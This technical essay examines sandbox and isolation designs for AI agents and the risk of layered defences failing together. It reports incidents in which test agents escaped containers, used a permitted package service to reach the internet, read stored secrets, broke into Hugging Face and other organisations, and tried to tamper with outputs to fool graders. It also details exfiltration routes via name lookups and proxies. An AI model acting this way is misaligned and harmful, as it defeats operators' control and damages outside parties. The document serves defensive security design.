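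While working on the proof, Zhou and colleagues found that a hostile guest kernel and a hostile hypervisor could have worked together to gain access to VeriSMo's secret key. AMD's unverified program for the same purpose had the same flaw, which AMD fixed after Zhou's team reported it in May 2023. Airlock's supervisor also faces an agent and a host that may cooperate, so ordinary testing could miss similar mistakes in its code.

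VeriSMo's proof does not cover Airlock either. It is for different code on a different processor, and VeriSMo does not check network or file requests. VeriSMo might still help move Airlock to other hardware. *Airlock* predicts that Intel could add the necessary functions to its TDX module but that AMD's design would be harder to adapt. It suggests, as one alternative, running the supervisor at a higher privilege level within the agent's own confidential machine. VeriSMo shows that a small program in that position can be fully verified, though OpenShell's supervisor is far larger.

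### What Airlock leaves out

*Airlock* does not defend against physical attacks such as TEE.fail, or against faults in the processor and its firmware. A broken RMM would expose both the agent's machine and the supervisor's. Denial of service is also out of scope, so a host can stop the agent at any time.

The researchers tried to reduce covert channels, which are indirect ways for an agent and a host to exchange data, but do not claim to have removed them. Timing and competition for shared hardware can still carry information. With current interrupt hardware, the host can also see that a signal is being sent between the two machines. The researchers expect a newer Arm design to hide this.

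The log records only what the agent requested from outside its machine, not all of its computations. Airlock also does not check whether the agent's work is correct or what a permitted action is for, so a hijacked agent can still submit a harmful change to the repository.

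## OpenAI's research sandboxes: the permitted service as the way out

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet through a service OpenAI had given them. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had several barriers around them, and the one that blocked direct internet connections worked. OpenAI described the incident in a technical report in August. The report is the company's own account, though outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, checked its key findings.

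### The design before July

Each training or test run got its own container, with a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install packages. In the tests that led to the incident, the container ran inside a parent virtual machine. OpenAI controlled the network separately, so an agent that took over its container would still be subject to the network rules.

Coding agents constantly need packages from public websites. OpenAI did not want containers to contact those sites directly, so it used JFrog's Artifactory to run an internal service that fetched packages from the internet and passed them on. Many runs shared one login for this service. Some runs could also use a web cache, which fetched pages under central rules.

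The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it without the safeguards it uses on its public products, to measure the models' full ability. The agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, and nobody had told them to escape. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 tasks remain unsolved by any model.

### What fell and what held

| Date in 2026 | Event |
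| --- | --- |
| May 26 | Agents first reached the internet through the package service |
| June 26 | Agents gained administrator control of the service |
| July 5–6 | OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it |
| July 8 | Agents reached the internet through the rebuilt service |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in, without knowing who was behind it |
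| July 19 | An alert led OpenAI to investigate |
| July 20 | OpenAI linked the activity to Hugging Face and informed the company |
| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly |

On July 9, two agents separately escaped their containers and gained root access in their parent virtual machines. One of them tried to connect to the internet directly, but the outbound controls blocked the connection. It then got out through the package service. Other agents had already used that route the day before, so escaping the container was not necessary to reach the internet.

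Early attempts to reach the internet through the rebuilt package service failed on July 6, and agents did not regain administrator control until July 13. On July 19 they used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to take over the server that ran the service. They also gained control of the server's cluster and read 956 secrets from OpenAI's secret store.

At Hugging Face, agents ran code on 41 production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

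Some models had tried to tamper with their outputs or message logs to fool the automatic graders, but none of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs that its monitors use. OpenAI was slow to act on warnings. One of its teams noticed forbidden internet access in May. In late June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents probing the network, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On July 19, more than five hours passed between the first alert and the first attempt to stop the runs, and in that time the agents read the secrets and took over the server.

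### Why the package service belonged to the boundary

OpenAI wanted to guarantee that these agents could not reach the internet. A designer can find out what such a guarantee depends on by listing every route from the agent to the internet and identifying what could block a request on each one.

| Route | What could refuse the request | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct connection | The outbound network controls | They refused it |
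| Through the package service | The service's own checks, and any limit on the sites it could contact | Agents got past the checks and reached sites of their choice |
| Through the web cache, if the run had access to it | The cache's central rules | In May, agents in an unrelated workload used it to write to Hugging Face |

The package route bypassed most of what looks like a stack of three barriers. The container and the virtual machine had to let the agent contact the service, because OpenAI wanted the agent to install packages, and the service had to reach the internet to fetch them. A firewall that limited the service to a few package sites would have added a barrier, but the agents could freely choose destinations, which suggests that no such limit was working.

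A service that the agent is allowed to reach, and that can itself reach the internet, is therefore part of the boundary and belongs to the trusted computing base for keeping the agent offline. OpenAI's trusted computing base included a large commercial product with user accounts, access tokens and plug-ins, and a flaw in any of these could let an agent out. Because many runs shared the service, it also connected runs that OpenAI meant to keep apart.

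Stronger isolation beneath the agent would not have blocked this route. The policy allowed the agent's requests to the package service, so it could have sent the same requests while running on a verified kernel or in a confidential virtual machine.

One remedy is to have a separate machine fetch packages in advance and to give the store that agents use no internet connection. An agent that took control of the store would still be offline, but it could supply altered software to other runs. During the incident, an agent replaced a trusted software image in the service's cache, although OpenAI found no sign that another run used it. Under this arrangement, agents would also be unable to get a package that nobody had copied, which is a nuisance when their tasks change every hour.

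### Whether independent controls are enough

OpenAI concludes that each security objective needs "multiple, overlapping, and independent security controls", so that agents would have to circumvent all of them at once.

The advice is sound, but independence would not have been enough here. The container and the outbound network controls were already separate mechanisms, and breaking one did not break the other, but they guarded different routes. The "overlapping" part of the advice matters more, because two controls reinforce each other only if the same attack has to pass both.

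The agents had weeks and defeated the barriers one at a time, so "simultaneously" is also too optimistic. A broken barrier stays broken until somebody notices and repairs it. Much of the value of a second barrier is therefore the time it gives the defender to do so, and OpenAI did not use the time it had in June.

The secret store that the agents read also held credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors, so the monitoring was less independent than it should have been. An attacker with those credentials might be able to keep the tool from detecting the attack. OpenAI now recommends extra controls to prevent and detect attacks on the controls themselves.

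### OpenAI's plan

On July 20, OpenAI required every workload in this environment to run in a microVM and at first blocked all outbound traffic. It also cut the workloads off from the package service, which it later removed from the environment.

The longer-term plan assumes that an individual workload, service or server may be compromised, including through a flaw that nobody knew about. It is a clear case of "assume breach". For high-risk or untrusted code, it has three main parts:

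- **Confined execution:** the code has to run in a sandbox based on a virtual machine, which restricts its access to the host.
- **Two network barriers:** one set of controls applies at the sandbox and a separate set at the surrounding cluster. Neither a workload nor a compromised service should be able to change its own network limits.
- **Hardened services:** OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing any service that the code can still reach, so that it does not offer an easier way out.

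High-risk workloads are not allowed direct internet access or "transitive" access through an intermediary. That rule addresses the July route. The microVM addresses a different weakness, which is how easily agents took over the layer around their container. It is still worth having, though agents have escaped from virtual machines in tests.

As an exception, high-risk workloads may use a cached internet service if a task needs it. Other research workloads may get live pages through it, case by case. By the reasoning above, this service is also part of the boundary, and an attacker will look there first. OpenAI's plan doesn't say whether the two network barriers run the same software, so outsiders cannot judge how separate they are.

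OpenAI is also adding sensors on its servers, decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them, and regular attacks by its own models to test the controls. Another program checks the models' written reasoning and actions for signs of trouble. If it raises a severe alert that staff cannot show to be false within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The company made that judgement in hindsight, knowing what to look for, but the rule about pausing does correct the mistake made in June.

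### Three failures with no virtual machine broken

Anthropic's tests had a simpler fault. The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. In three of them, a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The earliest dated from April, and Anthropic had not known about any of them. The models were working in a test environment run by Irregular, an outside company. By September, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case and explained that a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet, although the instructions described a simulation. The next barrier was the target organisations' own defences. Anthropic was able to find the break-ins months later because the records of the runs had survived.

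The fault in Docker Sandboxes was in the supervisor. The product runs coding agents in microVMs, and a proxy on the host holds the developer's real keys. Docker's *Manage credentials* explains that the proxy adds a key to an outgoing request, much as Airlock's supervisor does. Third-party add-ons called kits list the sites that should receive each key, and the developer approves the list.

IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务* reports that after the first approval, the proxy checked only that the developer had approved the service, such as GitHub, and no longer checked the destination. A malicious update to a kit could therefore get the real key sent to an attacker. The log would show an ordinary permitted connection with no mention of the key. PCQuest reports that the flaw affected 13 services and that Docker fixed it in version 0.55.0 on November 30, 2026. The microVM remained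 intact, and the next barrier was any limits on the leaked key.

For the software company in the earlier examples, this means that keeping the repository token with a supervisor protects it only if the supervisor checks the destination each time it sends the token.

The third case concerns name lookups, the requests that turn a website's name into a numerical address. The code interpreter in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, has a "sandbox" mode that is supposed to have no network access. In March 2026, The Hacker News reported that the security company BeyondTrust had found this mode still allowed name lookups. A lookup can reach a server that the domain's owner controls, so an attacker who owns a domain can use lookups to get data out and send instructions back. The attacker could reach any cloud data the interpreter had permission to read.

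Amazon called the behaviour intended and told customers who need complete isolation to use a different mode, with a private network and a filter for name lookups. Docker registered a similar gap in its own product as a flaw. OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, reports that Docker Sandboxes applied its list of permitted sites to web traffic but not to name lookups. Docker's position is easier to defend, because a customer who reads "no network access" has no reason to suspect that lookups are exempt.

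### Tracekit Box: recording every way out

*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source sandbox designed to control the ways out. Each agent job gets its own Firecracker microVM with no network card, which also removes the device that PwnEscape used. The guest can communicate only with a program on the host, over a few fixed channels. That program requests approval for each outgoing connection from a separate signer, which records the decision. Airlock mediates an agent's requests similarly, but Tracekit Box does so from an ordinary host.

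When an agent asks to connect to a website on the operator's approved list, the host looks up the address itself, so the guest never makes a name lookup. The host refuses any address on a private network, even if the operator has listed it, so the agent could not reach an internal package service like OpenAI's. If the address is acceptable, the signer checks the request against its policy, and the host connects to the exact address it checked.

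For a site not on the list, a person on the host also has to approve the connection within two minutes. The host looks up the site's name only after that approval, because the lookup itself could leak data. Ghosh cites a case that OpenAI reported in September, in which an agent in one of its training sandboxes used name lookups to reach an outside chatbot.

Real keys stay on the host, which adds each one only to requests for specified sites. The agent returns its code changes as a patch, and the signer approves or rejects each file before the host writes any of them. If the signer stops responding, the host refuses every new command and connection. At the end of a job, the operator can export the signed records as a file that anyone can check for later changes.

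The project passed all 13 of its end-to-end checks on real hardware. Automated tests with malformed input found nine flaws, which the project has fixed. The most serious could have sent a real key to the wrong site while the record showed only the approved one, much like the Docker flaw. The host program that controls the exits is part of the boundary, and the project has about 25,600 lines of code. Nobody has yet tested the project against a capable agent trying to get out.

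An approved site can also pass data on to other sites. Tracekit Box's ready-made list of approved sites for the Go programming language includes a public package service that fetches files from other sites on request. An agent could use this service to send the company's source code to a site the operator never approved, and the record would show a permitted connection to the package service. The only remedy Ghosh offers is to shorten the list.

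Tracekit Box has to trust its host completely. The first version does not use Firecracker's jailer, so an attacker who takes over the monitor runs as the same user as the program that holds the keys. The attacker would still have to get past Firecracker's system-call filter, but one who did and took over the host could read the keys and approve any connection. The signer is on the same host, so the attacker could also sign false records. A witness on another machine can countersign the log as it grows, which would expose any later change to older entries, but the tests did not use one.

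## Whether stacked layers fail together

The loss of Tracekit Box's keys, approvals and log along with their host is an example of common-cause failure, in which one fault or one attacker's skill defeats several layers at once. Because of such failures, multiplying the rates at which attacks get through each layer is not a reliable way to estimate how many get through both. If one attack in a hundred gets through each of two layers, one in 10,000 can be expected to get through both only if the layers fail independently.

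### The chance of breaking both layers

Take an attack that has to break two layers in turn. Let *a* be the chance that a particular attacker breaks the first layer, and *b* the chance that the same attacker then breaks the second. This attacker gets through both with probability *ab*. The operator doesn't know which attacker will turn up, and so needs the average of *ab* over all of them:

P(both) = E[*ab*] = E[*a*]E[*b*] + Cov(*a*, *b*)

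Here E is the average over attackers and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if attackers who do well against one layer also tend to do well against the other. Multiplying the two averages gives the right answer only if the covariance is zero.

The formula comes from research on software reliability. Engineers of critical systems sometimes have several teams write the same program, then run all the versions and take a majority vote, hoping to outvote any one team's mistake. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) defines an input's difficulty as the proportion of programmers whose version would get it wrong. It shows that two versions fail independently only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise they fail together more often than independent versions would, even if the teams never communicate, because both tend to fail on the hard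 inputs.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that have to use different methods. An input that is hard for one method may be easy for the other, so the covariance can in theory be negative, in which case the two versions fail together less often than independent versions would. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied the model to two intrusion detectors, with attacks in place of inputs. The mathematics is the same when averaging over attackers instead of attacks.

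In all three of the following examples, each layer on its own falls 1% of the time.

| Attackers | Chance of breaking both layers | Chance of breaking the second layer after the first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All have a 1% chance against each layer, independently | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| A tenth have a 10% chance against each layer, and the rest have none | 1 in 1,000 | 10% |
| One in a hundred breaks everything, and the rest break nothing | 1 in 100 | 100% |

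In the second example, the chance of breaking both layers is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001. The product of the averages accounts for 0.0001 of this and the covariance for the other 0.0009. In the third example, the second layer adds no protection.

An operator who tested each layer separately would measure 1% every time and could not tell the three cases apart. Testing the layers together is better, but measuring a very rare joint failure takes a huge number of trials. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify an assumption of independence when the required failure rate is extremely low.

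The last column of the table matters most to a designer who assumes a breach, because a break in one layer is evidence of the attacker's skill. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, gives the example of an emergency cooling system with two similar pumps. If one fails to start, conditions are probably harsh, so the other is more likely to fail too. Similarly, an attacker who has broken out of a microVM is probably much more skilled than average, so the next layer has to be judged by how likely it is to stop that attacker.

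### Many runs

A chance of 1 in 1,000 may sound acceptable for a single task, but an operator may run an agent thousands of times a day. If each run has probability *p* of breaking both layers and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If *p* is 1 in 1,000, at least one success is more likely than not after about 700 runs, and the chance rises to 99.995% after 10,000 runs. If the layers are fully independent, *p* is 1 in 10,000, and the chance after 10,000 runs is still 63%.

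However, runs of the same model are not really independent. In the second example, a company that runs one model 10,000 times faces the same attacker each time. There is a nine in ten chance that this model can never get out. If it can, it gets through both layers in 1% of its runs and will almost certainly do so within the first thousand. The company's overall risk is therefore about 10%, rather than the nearly 100% it would be if the runs were independent. A long record of safe runs is good evidence about that model used in that way, but much of this evidence no longer applies when the company switches to a new model. If different outsiders hijack its agents through prompt injection, the runs are closer to independent, and the calculation that assumes independence is the better guide.

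### Evidence from programs and operating systems

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reports the best-known test of independence. Students at two American universities worked separately from the same specification to write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random cases and compared its results with those of a trusted version.

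Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were correct more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two failed together on 1,255 of the cases, about ten times as many as expected if they failed independently, and eight failed together on two cases. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For instance, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round the numbers. Programmers from different universities shared mistakes, so a common teacher does not explain them.

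Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. Using the same specification, they obtained 48 acceptable versions from a range of models, in three programming languages. Two or more versions failed together on 429 of a million cases, whereas 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Voting still reduced failures from an average of 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three, and about two thirds of the possible groups never failed. Knight and Leveson also cautioned that their result did not make multiple versions useless.

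The choice of model affects whether programs fail together more than the choice of language does. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested programs by 12 models on 224 problems. Voting among the programs achieved less than half of the improvement expected if they had failed independently, and less than 30% when one model wrote all the versions. An operator who has one model write both the supervisor and the filter around it should therefore expect some of the same mistakes in both.

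These experiments probably make diversity look more useful against an attacker than it is. They used random or prepared test cases, while an attacker searches for cases that cause failures. A vote also goes wrong only if several programs fail on the same input, but an attacker can get through layers that have no flaw in common by using a different flaw against each. Dinaburg's agent did this in its last escape, which combined flaws in QEMU and the host kernel.

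Shared flaws make the attacker's work easier, and they are common in related operating systems. In *Analysis of operating system diversity for intrusion tolerance*, Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2013) examined 2,270 flaws reported in 11 systems between 1994 and 2011.

| Pair of systems | Flaws in the first | Flaws in the second | Flaws in both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Windows 2000 and Windows 2003 | 495 | 560 | 265 |
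| Debian and Red Hat (both Linux) | 213 | 444 | 66 |
| OpenBSD and Windows 2003 | 153 | 560 | 2 |
| NetBSD and Ubuntu | 143 | 90 | 0 |

The figures include applications that come with each system. When Garcia's team counted only flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network on a server stripped of applications, Debian and Red Hat shared 13. The most widespread flaw was in how six systems handled internet connections, and it could only make a machine unavailable.

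The data are old, and the database may omit some systems that a flaw affects. *Toward Understanding Operating System Defects* (2026) also finds clear differences between Linux, Android and HarmonyOS, but in the kinds of defect rather than in the number they share.

Many agent sandboxes run a Linux guest on a Linux host, so a flaw that gives an agent control of the guest's kernel may also exist in the host's. The agent cannot exploit the flaw on the host directly, because a guest does not make system calls to the host. But if the agent then takes control of the virtual machine monitor, it can try the same exploit on the host's kernel, provided the jailer's filter permits the necessary system calls. Running a different kernel on the host would prevent this reuse, but that kernel would still have its own flaws.

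### What microVMs, enclaves and verified kernels share

The formula applies only if the attack has to pass both layers. To read a neighbour's confidential virtual machine, an agent must escape from its own microVM and then defeat the neighbour's enclave. If the neighbour is an ordinary guest, the agent only has to escape from its microVM. Even when an attack has to pass both layers, they may depend on the same parts.

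| Shared part | MicroVM | Enclave | Verified kernel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Processor | Keeps guests' memory apart | Encrypts private memory and signs attestations | Must work as the proof assumes |
| Firmware | Starts the host | Sets up the memory protection | Runs before the proof begins to apply |
| Host kernel | Enforces both the virtual machine and the jail | Can stop the guest but should not be able to read it | The verified kernel takes its place |
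| Update channel | Delivers the monitor and the host kernel | Delivers the firmware and the guest image | Delivers the kernel, perhaps in an unproved version |
| Administrator | Turns on the jailer | Decides which attestations to accept | Sets the permissions |

The host kernel is the weakest of these parts for a microVM, as PwnEscape showed. *A Survey of Fuzzing Open-Source Operating Systems* (2025) counts more than 9,300 reported flaws in the kernels of the main open-source systems since 2004. Enclaves and verified kernels both reduce reliance on the host kernel, but they still need a sound processor, and the recent hardware attacks make that doubtful.

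An attacker who controls the update channel or the administrator's account may not need to exploit any flaw. With the administrator's account, they could switch off the jailer, approve a malicious enclave and give the agent's compartment access to everything else. Having separate administrators for each layer would make this harder, as would requiring two people to approve each change.

Engineers of physical systems often summarise such dependence with the beta factor, the probability that when one component fails, a common cause has disabled the others too. Littlewood cites a hardware study that put it between 0.07 and 0.4, based on the available data. If two layers each failed 1% of the time, both would fail together in roughly 7 to 40 cases in 10,000, compared with 1 if they were independent. Nobody has comparable data for agent sandboxes, so the range illustrates the size of the problem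 and is not an estimate for any product.

The attacker is also a common cause of failure. Littlewood and Strigini report the standard objection to redundancy in security, that anyone who can defeat one copy of a defence can easily defeat a second. They answer that this depends on the attack. Guessing a different password for each of 13 servers takes thirteen times the effort of guessing one, but if all 13 share a back door, the extra effort is minimal.

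AI models strengthen the objection, because one model can have skills that would normally require several specialists. In SandboxEscapeBench, for instance, Claude Mythos Preview escaped through configuration mistakes, container software and the kernel. A new model can also make every layer more likely to be broken on the day it is released. An operator who used last year's models to estimate each layer's risk may then find that all the estimates are too low.

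A designer can choose layers that require different abilities to defeat. Littlewood and Strigini call this "tailored diversity", and want each layer to be strongest against the attacks most likely to get through the others. A confidential virtual machine in a guarded building is a reasonable example, because an agent skilled at finding kernel flaws cannot attach a device to the server's memory. This advantage disappears if software alone or a leaked attestation key can defeat the enclave.

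### How a proof changes the risk

An ordinary layer almost certainly has flaws, and its strength depends on how hard they are to find, whereas a verified layer may have none. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) analyzes what this possibility adds to a system's reliability. Its motivating case was the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which has a complex software shutdown system and a much simpler hard-wired one.

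Their argument carries over to a microVM on a verified kernel. Let *q* be the probability that the kernel has any flaw that would let an attacker through. If it has none, even the best attacker fails. If it has one, assume the worst, that everyone who breaks the microVM also breaks the kernel. Then, approximately,

P(both) ≤ *C* + E[*a*] × *q*

where *C* is the probability of a common fault that defeats both layers, such as a faulty processor. The covariance has gone, because whether the kernel has a flaw does not depend on who is attacking. If E[*a*] and *q* are both 1% and *C* is negligible, the chance of breaking both is at most 1 in 10,000, even if only the most skilled attackers get through the microVM.

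The verified kernel also changes the risk over many runs. Given enough runs, some agent will probably break the microVM. If the second layer is an ordinary one, the chance that an agent breaks both layers then rises towards 100%. If it is the verified kernel, that chance levels off at about *q*, or 1%, because repeated attempts can't succeed if the kernel has no flaw. The operator trades occasional escapes for a small chance that the same exploit works on every server running the kernel.

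A small *q* is hard to justify. Even a layer with a machine-checked proof can fail if an assumption is false or the specification is wrong. seL4's developers fixed two such faults in verified configurations in 2026, so 1% would be optimistic for a whole kernel. The figure should be higher for a kernel with unproved device code.

*C* is no easier to estimate. Littlewood and Rushby suggest 1 in 100,000 for a simple safety system whose two halves share almost nothing. A microVM and a verified kernel on the same server share a processor, so their *C* is likely to be far higher and may well be larger than the rest of the formula.

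### Time to notice an attack

Layers that fail together can still be worth having, because breaking each one takes time. In the third example, one attacker in 100 can break every layer. If the operator notices and stops 90% of these attackers between the first break and the second, only one attacker in 1,000 gets through. Garcia and colleagues make a related argument for running different operating systems. An attacker who needs several unknown flaws takes longer to find them, and developers may repair the first before the attacker finds the last.

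The delay helps only if someone is watching and has the authority to stop the agent. OpenAI's staff did not stop the agent after the warning in June. Dinaburg's agent spent 12 hours on its last escape, which would be plenty of time for an operator who investigates odd behaviour in a sandbox but would not help one who restarts the sandbox automatically.

Detection can also fail for the same reason as the layers, because an attacker skilled enough to break both layers may also be skilled enough to avoid detection. The 90% in the example is therefore probably too high for the attackers who matter most, even if the alarm runs on a separate machine.

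A layer also causes most of this delay only once for each flaw, because an attacker who keeps the finished exploit can use it much faster on the next server. An operator who catches the first escape has to fix that flaw on every other host before someone exploits it there.

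## The designs compared, breach by breach

The designs in the earlier sections plan for different breaks. The table compares them, with OpenAI's research sandboxes as they were before July 2026.

| Design | Assumed hostile | Still trusted | What holds after a break | Evidence | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firecracker | The guest, which may capture its monitor | Host kernel and processor | If the monitor falls, the jailer still protects the host. If the host kernel falls, nothing on that server is safe. | Wide commercial use, a memory leak at Vercel, and a laboratory escape without the jailer | Under 5 MB of extra memory per microVM |
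| Confidential Containers | The host and other pods | Processor, firmware, software in the pod, and attestation service | If the host falls, the pod's memory stays private. If the pod's kernel falls, the hypervisor still protects the host. | Published attacks on the processors, and flaws in the guest's policy checks | Special processors, an attestation service, and a poorer view of the agent |
| seL4 | Every program outside the kernel | Kernel, processor, start-up code and permissions | If one compartment falls, the others hold. | Proofs and a red-team exercise | 11 person-years for the first proof, and proofs for a single core only |
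| Nitro Isolation Engine | Guests and the rest of the hypervisor | Engine, Rust compiler, processor and Nitro Cards | If the hypervisor falls, guests' memory stays private. | A partial proof that outsiders cannot yet check | A separate EC2 machine for each agent |
| Airlock | The agent's kernel and the host, even if they cooperate | Processor, firmware and the supervisor's machine | If the agent's kernel falls, the network policy, token and log hold. If the supervisor falls, earlier log entries hold. | Prototype measurements and a written analysis | A second virtual machine per agent, and a third more local running time |
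| OpenAI's earlier sandboxes | The agent's code | Network controls and the package service | When a container and its virtual machine fell, the block on direct connections held. It did not cover the package service. | A real incident | Little inconvenience for agents, but break-ins at OpenAI and Hugging Face |

These kinds of evidence are hard to rank, because a proof covers every input but only under its assumptions, while an incident shows that a failure can happen but gives little evidence of how often. seL4 has the most reassuring record because of its red-team exercise, although that exercise tested a helicopter, which is very different from a server running many agents. Airlock's threat model fits agents best, but nobody has reported an attempt to break it.

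### The closest anyone has come to all three

No published or deployed system appears to combine a microVM, a hardware enclave and a verified kernel. Several projects combine two of them, or something close to all three.

The closest published design is IceCap, a research hypervisor from Arm. *Private delegated computations using strong isolation* (Brossard, Bryant and colleagues, 2022) presents it as a substitute for an enclave on Arm processors that lack the hardware for one. seL4 runs at the bottom, with an ordinary Linux host in a virtual machine above it. The host drives the devices and allocates memory and processor time to the guests, but it has no right to read their memory. Each guest has its own monitor, which has under 1,000 lines of code according to *seL4 + TrustZone*, a talk about the project. Calculations ran about 1.8% slower than in a Firecracker guest.

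The main part IceCap lacks is a hardware enclave. Only seL4 protects the guests' memory, so an attacker who defeats seL4 can read it. Attestation was only a placeholder in 2022. The proofs cover seL4 but not the other services that IceCap trusts. IceCap's whole trusted computing base has about 40,000 lines of code, while *seL4 Microkernel for virtualization use-cases* (2022) puts seL4 itself at 9,000 to 18,000, depending on the processor.

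The closest system that a customer can rent may be a Nitro enclave on a Graviton5 server. AWS's *What is Nitro Enclaves?* describes a highly constrained virtual machine with attestation, no permanent storage, and no connection except a local channel to its parent machine. On Graviton5, the Nitro Isolation Engine should be running beneath the enclave, although that description does not mention it.

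This design lacks hardware that protects the enclave from AWS's most privileged software. AWS encrypts all memory on its recent Graviton machines, but mentions a separate key for each guest only on machines with AMD's SEV-SNP. The engine's proof is also incomplete. A parent machine can have at most four enclaves, so enclaves would suit a few supervisors better than many agents.

An operator cannot easily add Firecracker to this arrangement. As of June 2026, AWS's *Use nested virtualization to run hypervisors in Amazon EC2 instances* listed only three families of machines that support nested virtualization, all with Intel processors. A customer therefore could not rent an ordinary Graviton5 virtual machine and run microVMs inside it.

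Other projects are further away. *Improving Confidential Computing with seL4* (Weidinger, 2025) describes Fraunhofer AISEC's work on running seL4 inside an AMD confidential virtual machine. At the time, the system could run a first "Hello World" program but had no attestation, and it ran on QEMU rather than a microVM's smaller monitor. Weidinger also warns that the complex firmware inside the guest gives attackers a lot to target.

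The company Neutrality is building Atoll, a cloud hypervisor based on seL4, and planned industrial trials for 2026. The seL4 Foundation says it offers a mathematical proof of isolation between customers. The threat model in Neutrality's *seL4 on Big Iron* (2025) covers escapes from virtual machines, attacks between them, and compromised storage and management software. Protecting customers from the server's owner would also require an enclave.

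### One hostile agent in a hypothetical full stack

Nobody has built the following stack. An Arm server runs seL4 as its hypervisor, because 64-bit Arm is the only platform where seL4's security proofs cover guests. Above seL4, a Linux host drives the devices and runs a jailed monitor for each microVM. The software company's coding agent works in a container inside one of these microVMs. A supervisor in a confidential virtual machine holds the repository token, controls the agent's only permitted route to the network, and sends its log to another computer. The Linux host can read the company's microVMs so that the operator can inspect them, but seL4 blocks its access to other customers' guests.

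The agent then installs a malicious package. The attacker behind it first escapes from the container and can reach other files and processes in the guest. The attacker gains little, because the agent could already read the source code, and the token, the log and the other customers remain protected. Software inside the guest would probably have to raise the alarm, since little has changed outside it.

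An attacker who takes over the guest's kernel can switch off that alarm and forge requests to the supervisor, but the supervisor still uses the token only for requests that its policy allows. The operator can check for changes to the kernel by reading the guest's memory from the Linux host, and frequent checks have a fair chance of detecting the attack.

If the attacker next captures the monitor, they control an unprivileged process that can make only a few system calls to the Linux host. The other guests and the token are still safe. This may be the best place for an alarm, because an uncompromised monitor should not need to make a forbidden call. A single refused call would justify stopping the microVM.

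Once the attacker controls the Linux host's kernel, the host's own alarms are useless. The attacker can read the company's other microVMs and send the source code out through the host's network card, bypassing the supervisor. seL4 still protects other customers' guests, and the processor and its firmware still protect the supervisor. The attacker can stop the supervisor, but its external log would then stop receiving entries, which a person or program on the other computer could notice. A firewall outside the server might also detect the source code leaving.

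An attacker who defeated seL4 would gain access to the memory of every ordinary guest on the server. To do so, they would probably look for a false assumption in the proof or for code the proof doesn't cover, such as the code that controls devices. The supervisor's private memory should remain protected, because Arm's hardware and firmware block the hypervisor from accessing it. An alarm on the server would be of little use, so the operator would have to rely on network records and other machines.

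The attacker has to compromise the supervisor's enclave to get the token itself. The attacker can then rewrite the policy and use every credential stored in the enclave. Any limits the repository places on the token still apply, and earlier log entries survive on the other computer. The first sign of the breach may be a login from an unfamiliar address.

A flaw in the processor or its firmware could expose the supervisor's memory even if the supervisor has no bugs. After that, nothing on the server is safe, and only other machines can limit the damage or record it. An attacker with a leaked attestation key might get the token without touching this server, in which case the chip's identifier would be the best clue.

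An attacker would not have to take these steps in order. The agent can send requests to the supervisor from the start, so a bug in how the supervisor handles them could give an attacker in the guest direct access to the token. The monitor, the Linux host and seL4 mainly protect other customers and would not prevent this, even though all three would still be intact. The company's source code is even more exposed, because the agent can read it before the attack begins and can send it to any approved site that accepts uploads.

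### Encrypted memory and inspection

In that stack, the operator could inspect the agent because it ran in an ordinary microVM. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (Hashimoto, Maeda and colleagues, 2026, translated from a 2012 article) explains that researchers have long liked this approach because a hypervisor can observe the guest's whole state and the guest cannot modify the code that observes it. The main difficulty is interpreting the raw memory that the hypervisor reads.

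A confidential virtual machine blocks this view for honest operators as well as intruders, because the hypervisor never has the keys that encrypt the guest's memory and registers (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, *AMD SEV-SNP*, 2026).

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) puts the monitor inside the enclave. The system is designed for regulators who need to check an AI model's behaviour without seeing its weights, the numbers that make up the model. It turns each user's prompt into a list of expected tool calls, permitted system calls and applicable regulations. The monitor, which runs inside an Intel TDX machine, compares each of the agent's actions with the list, blocks any that do not match, and records the decision as evidence that several regulators can check.

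KNOX assumes the attacker can influence only outside material the agent reads, such as web pages. It does not address an agent that takes over the kernel beneath the monitor. If that happened, the monitor would be compromised too, and the host could not detect the compromise.

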